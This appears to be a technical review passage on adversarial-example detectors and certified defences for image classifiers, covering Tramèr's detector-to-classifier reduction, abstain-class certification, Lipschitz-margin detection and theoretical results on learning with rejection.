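Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task in which a defender who keeps computing after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat any fixed model trained with the same resources. The task is artificial and generative (an input can have many valid answers), and the proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, so the result is weak evidence about image classifiers.

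### Twelve of fourteen detectors

The reduction gives a quick check on published results. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, so experts would have doubted a claim of 90%. Tramèr argues that they should have doubted a claim of 90% for a detector at 8/255 just as much.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors. Where a paper didn't report robust accuracy with detection, Tramèr estimated a minimum by subtracting the FPR, the share of adversarial examples missed and the error rate on clean images from 100%. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a minimum robust accuracy of 56% at an L2 budget of 4. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at a budget of 2.

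The table shows some of the other detectors. The fourth column is the least robust accuracy with detection that the published results imply.

| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Detector at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
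| Odds test | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

By Tramèr's count, the results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, though "far" overstates the gap for a few of them. One ImageNet detector, for example, is listed at 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier.

These results are a reason to doubt the detectors, but they don't refute them. Nobody has proved that a much more robust classifier is impossible, and human vision suggests that one can exist. A detector's inventors might have made a breakthrough in classification without noticing. But none of the papers claimed one, and many of the detectors apply a simple statistical test to a network's activations. Similarly simple ideas had failed to make classifiers robust.

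Tramèr also counts detection rates against fixed attacks as worst-case results, though some researchers, including those who introduced LID, did not intend to claim that much. The check may therefore mostly identify detectors that nobody had attacked properly, and attackers later defeated several of them.

A detector can pass the check and still be weak. The odds test passed, but attackers broke it. RLT's first adaptive result at 8/255 would also have passed easily, but a simple change to the attack cut that result by about half.

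### Guarantees from an extra class

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image. One such defence adds an "abstain" class to the classifier and trains the whole network together. For a clean image with label y, the proof must show that, for every perturbation within the budget, either y or "abstain" has a higher logit than every wrong class.

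Checking every altered image is impossible, so the proof uses bounds. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates a range for every activation, layer by layer. For example, if activation a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and activation b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges always include every value the activations can take, but they can become much too wide after several layers because the method ignores how activations vary together. The method may then fail to prove that a network is robust on an image even when it is.

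A detector of this kind by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% certified robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and 32% at 16/255. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The close match fits the factor of two in the theorem, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because the reduction doesn't make a better certified detector implausible. With unlimited computing time, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every altered image.

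*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) used several abstain classes instead of one. Adversarial examples fell into only a few of these classes unless the training was also changed. With that change, certified accuracy was higher than with a single abstain class, by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST.

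On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.4, the option to abstain still raised the error rate on clean images, from 2.3% for a network trained with interval bounds alone to 4.7% for Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector. PGD's success rate fell from 6.7% to 4.2%.

### Guarantees from the classifier's lead

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* gives a guarantee based on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch a change to its input. Let q be the lead of the highest output over the next one. An attack has to turn the correct class's lead, q(x), into a lead for another class, q(x̂). An L2 change of at most ε can shift the difference between two outputs by at most √2·L·ε, so

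q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε

Since q(x) can't be negative, an adversarial example's lead is at most √2·L·ε. A detector that rejects every input with a lead at or below this bound catches every adversarial example within the budget, however the attacker made it. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, it would reject any input with a lead of 0.71 or less.

This requires a known and fairly small L. SortNet meets that condition because it is designed so that L is at most 1. Ordinary networks don't, so the paper estimates L for them separately around each input. The table compares the guaranteed detector on SortNet with the simpler of the paper's two estimated versions on VGG16, an ordinary network, for CIFAR-10 images.

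| L2 budget | SortNet: FPR | VGG16: FPR | VGG16: share of BIM examples certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | – | – |

Both detectors caught every adversarial example in these tests, but the budgets are small. An L2 budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change about 650 of the 3,072 colour values by one step each. SortNet's detector rejects nearly all clean images at a budget of 1.0, well below the L2 length of 1.7 that the usual L∞ budget allows. In a separate L∞ test on VGG16, the paper's other estimated detector caught every attack at 2/255 but rejected 90.5% of clean images.

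The estimated version runs ten steps of BIM to look for an image within ε that has a different label, and uses the result to estimate L. If we substitute that estimate into the detector's test, most of the terms cancel, and the detector rejects an input exactly when the search finds a different label. This is a practical version of Tramèr's converse, except that it searches within ε instead of ε/2. A perfect search within ε would catch every adversarial example, because the original image is within that distance and has a different label. It would also reject every clean image that has an adversarial example within ε, which explains the high FPR.

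The detector on VGG16 can therefore miss an attack only if its own search fails, and the certified share is meant to show how often a proof rules this out. But the condition for a certificate depends on the clean original, so a defender can't check it for an incoming image. The share also depends on the attack. At a budget of 0.1, it fell from 76% for BIM to 9% for an adaptive attack that maximized the wrong class's lead. A more thorough estimate of L raised the certified share to 98%. The detector still caught every adaptive example on CIFAR-10, but only 87% on ImageNet at the same budget. Its results on ordinary networks are best read as experimental evidence, like those of other detectors.

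Making the classifier more robust through adversarial training reduced the false positive rate on VGG16 at a budget of 0.5 from 92.7% to 29.8%, while the detector still caught 98.4% of PGD examples. We would expect this from the converse, in which a more robust classifier gives a better detector.

Tramèr's proof doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image. If one patch changes the top-left corner and another changes the bottom-right, the combined change isn't a patch of twice the size, so the triangle inequality fails. Certified detection is still possible for patches. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) calls a clean image certified if the detector is sure to warn about every patched version that fools the classifier, and the guarantee covers only certified images.

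### Learning when to abstain

All these guarantees assume a limit on the perturbation. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) dropped that limit and let the attacker choose any test inputs. Their algorithm is guaranteed to make few errors on those inputs and to reject few inputs like the training data, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the defence.

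The guarantee depends on three other assumptions:

- The set of rules that the algorithm can learn has a bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one.
- The algorithm has all the test inputs, without labels, before it answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires this as well as the option to abstain.
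- The algorithm can efficiently find the rule that makes the fewest errors on a set of labelled examples.

Deep networks fit these assumptions badly. Their VC dimension is finite but usually so large that the guarantee would need far more data than anyone has, and finding the best network is generally infeasible. A service that has to respond to each image as it arrives also can't wait for the whole test set.

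Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all attackers with roughly the square root of the defence's computing power, or an attack that fools all defenders with roughly the square root of the attack's. The defence may flag inputs, but it only has to flag them at a different rate in attacked batches than in natural ones, so it is closer to a test of the whole batch than of each input. The guarantees are also weak. With one choice of constants, the defence may get 54% of attacked inputs wrong, or flag them at a rate that differs by only 0.1 percentage points from the rate for natural inputs. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two cases applies to a task such as CIFAR-10.

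Rejection also has drawbacks, some of which Tramèr's definition leaves out. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that in a two-class problem, abstaining can improve robustness only by worsening performance on clean inputs, however the defender decides when to abstain. Tramèr counts rejecting a clean image as an error, but not rejecting an altered one. An attacker could exploit this by adding faint noise to ordinary images until the system refuses to answer. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, therefore penalize the rejection of altered images, and the penalty can be larger for smaller perturbations. They reduced the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, in tests that included strong adaptive attacks.
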